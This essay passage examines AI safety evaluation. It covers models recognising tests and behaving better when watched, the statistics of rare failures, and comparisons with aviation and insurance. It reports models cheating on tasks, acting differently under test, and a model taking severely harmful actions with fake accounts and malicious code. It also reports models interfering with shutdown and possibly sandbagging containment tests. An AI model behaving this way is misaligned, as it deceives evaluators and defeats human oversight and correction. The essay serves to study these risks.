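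In December 2026 AISI reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 had considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Anthropic's own audit comes closer to measuring whether this awareness affects what the model does. In 43% of the audit's transcripts, readings of the model's internal activity connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little idea whether the awareness made behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

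A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that invited cheating, and the model cheated in 34% of runs. Adding a line to the instructions saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut this to 7%. The same line cut the previous version's rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls the results very tentative.

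These figures come from different models and tests, but together they illustrate the problem. If a model cheated on 34% of ordinary tasks and 7% of recognised tests, and recognised 96% of tests, a tester would measure

0.96 × 7% + 0.04 × 34% = 8.1%,

less than a quarter of the true rate. Running more of the same tests would make the figure more precise without making it more accurate.

Test awareness also makes it hard to know whether newer models are safer. When Anthropic recreated parts of its worst incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models behaved in similar ways about 30% of the time. But the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports a related disagreement over the British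 incident, about whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because they were aware of the test.

Testers have some remedies. AISI has built a tool that makes tests look more like ordinary use, and Apollo Research wants outside testers to have access to a model's internal workings. Testers can also assume that the model will misbehave, tell it to escape, and check whether the safeguards hold. This resembles the rule that a building must survive the loss of a column. The result then depends less on whether the model would have behaved well unobserved, but the model could still hold back or refuse to try at all, as Mythos 5.2 did many times.

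### Three million trials

By the rule of three, showing that a model fails less than once in a million tasks takes about three million representative trials without a failure. That is easier to reach than the three billion flying hours an aircraft system needs, because copies of a model can run in parallel. The runs in Anthropic's incidents involved between 10 and 34 hours of work. Three million runs of ten hours would take one copy about 3,400 years, but 10,000 copies could finish in about four months. By then the developer may have released a new model, and strictly speaking the trials would have to start again.

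Making the trials representative is harder. Anthropic's 481 million transcripts would be enough if only the number mattered, but they came mostly from training and tests. The company had never tried a hacking exercise that both gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its limits. Running more exercises of other kinds, however many, would not have tested that combination.

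Test awareness reduces the sample further. Suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, so that only unrecognised tests provide evidence. If it recognises 96% of them, only 120,000 of three million clean trials count as evidence, which bounds the failure rate at 1 in 40,000. The tester would need 75 million clean trials to restore a bound of 1 in a million, and could not calculate that number without knowing the recognition rate.

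Even a failure rate of one in a million could be too high. At that rate, a service that handled 100 million tasks a day would fail about 100 times a day. Most of these failures might be trivial, but the trials would not show how much damage the worst one could do.

### How AI compares with airliners

Downer credits the safety of airliners to heavy use of nearly identical aircraft, thorough investigation and slow changes in design. AI does better than aviation on the first, because developers run enormous numbers of identical copies. They can also keep a transcript of each copy, and investigators can do what air crash investigators cannot: restart a run at a chosen moment, change one piece of evidence and see what the model does next. When Anthropic did this with Mythos 5's worst run, the model stopped only when given unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet. However, identical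 copies share the same faults, so a failure that an airline would meet in one aircraft at a time could appear across a whole AI service in a day.

Investigation has been patchier. OpenAI used to monitor only what it considered its riskiest work, and Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) quotes the head of Hugging Face calling close attention to agents' logs elementary. Anthropic took seven months to find its January incident. METR, a non-profit that assesses AI risks, reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report, but Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic could veto or redact the review. Anthropic redacted nothing, but it held a veto that airlines do not have over crash reports.

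Access has since improved. METR and another research group published independent reports on the Hugging Face incident. METR also has an agreement, lasting at least eight weeks, that allows employees to share confidential information for an investigation of Anthropic's four incidents.

Feedback from failures already works in some cases. OpenAI replayed cases in which an agent had taken unwanted actions and found that its new monitoring caught considerably more of them and missed only minor ones. Like any replay, the test covered only failures that OpenAI already knew about.

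AI differs from aviation most in how quickly designs change. A new model can differ from its predecessor in what it learned and how it behaves, and developers often cannot explain why. Anthropic found no single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning. The company has occasionally slowed down to check its work. In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month, flagged more than 10% of the tasks for faults such as rewarding cheating, and returned the flagged tasks to use only after repairing them. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August. These pauses resemble grounding a faulty aircraft, except that the companies themselves decided when to stop and resume.

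AI companies can therefore learn quickly from frequent, visible failures. Aviation's record gives much less reason for confidence about a rare failure in a model that has been in use for six weeks.

### Insurers exclude AI

Some insurers are treating AI like other risks with little data, by seeking to exclude it or cover it separately. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related liabilities from some business policies, although AIG had no immediate plans to use its exclusions. Since January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, whose wind procedure many insurers had used before Hurricane Andrew, has offered standard wording that excludes generative AI from general liability cover. The wording is optional, and a few insurers sell separate policies for AI failures.

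The risk is unusually hard to spread when many businesses use the same AI model. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses for up to $1 million each and expects 1% of them to claim in a year, for a total of at most $100 million. If all of them use the same model and one fault harms them in the same week, the insurer could owe $10 billion. After Hurricane Andrew, insurers could simulate storms from a century of weather records, but they have no such records for AI.

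An exclusion shows only that the insurer cannot price the danger of AI or does not want to cover it, not that AI is especially dangerous. Businesses that lose their cover also lose a useful signal, because higher premiums for risky uses of AI would give them a reason to avoid those uses.

### How much caution is enough?

Dan Hendrycks, a machine-learning researcher who directs the Center for AI Safety, largely agrees with Taleb. Hendrycks teaches AI safety as a branch of safety engineering and holds that competent risk management has to consider rare events with enormous impact, including ones nobody can predict. Many of the design principles he recommends, such as spare safeguards and giving each part of a system as little access as it needs, work without a forecast. But they don't specify how many safeguards to add, which was the engineers' complaint about Taleb's advice to love redundancy.

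Other researchers think theory can make up for some of the missing record. Palisade Research, which has tested whether models resist being switched off, points out that researchers predicted such resistance decades ago. In its experiments, some models interfered with a shutdown even after explicit instructions to allow it. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* describes a May 2026 AISI report, based on 25 expert interviews, on how oversight could weaken. Seven months later, AISI measured some of that weakening. These forecasts came before the evidence, so they are worth more than warnings that investigators find after an accident. But a fair assessment would also count the predictions that have failed.

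Theory is most useful when the record looks good. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, judged most language models of the time to be pretty well aligned but still worried a great deal about later ones. Unlike Taleb's turkey, he had a theoretical reason to think that the future might differ from the past.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan put more weight on protection outside the model. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and urge institutional reform. For example, a hospital that can treat patients without its computers is better off whether an AI agent, a criminal or a faulty update disables them. This is robustness in Taleb's sense, and much of it would be worth having even if AI did not exist.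 Its weakness is that institutions usually take longer to change than developers take to train a new model.

Advocates of a pause want to slow the development of models instead. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was broad scientific agreement that developers could build it safely, and strong public support. Anthropic favours something milder, a verifiable mechanism for coordinating the pace of development across the industry. A slower pace would bring AI closer to Downer's conditions, because each design would have a longer record before the next replaced it. It would also delay the benefits of better models, and a company that slowed down alone might lose its place to a less careful one.

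Critics answer that precaution against unspecified dangers has no stopping point. If nobody has thought of the danger, no evidence can show that it has gone, and the case for one more safeguard is always as good as the case for the last. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a general version of this objection in *Laws of Fear* (2005), arguing that the precautionary principle, taken literally, forbids every option because regulation and delay carry risks too. Taleb and four co-authors replied in a 2014 paper on genetically modified crops that strict precaution should apply only to harm that could spread everywhere and be irreversible. That sets a limit in principle, but a main disagreement is whether advanced AI could do such harm.

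The critics' argument is good against an open-ended pause but weaker against measures with a known price. A developer needs only a very rough estimate of the danger to judge whether to spend another 20% on computing for monitoring, or to build a switch that stops a model in 35 seconds. TEPCO could have made the same kind of judgement about its generators. A pause could also have a stopping point if its advocates specified one beforehand. For instance, it could end once the strongest available models had failed to break a containment test over several months. The advocates would still have to rule out that the models had recognised the test and deliberately underperformed.
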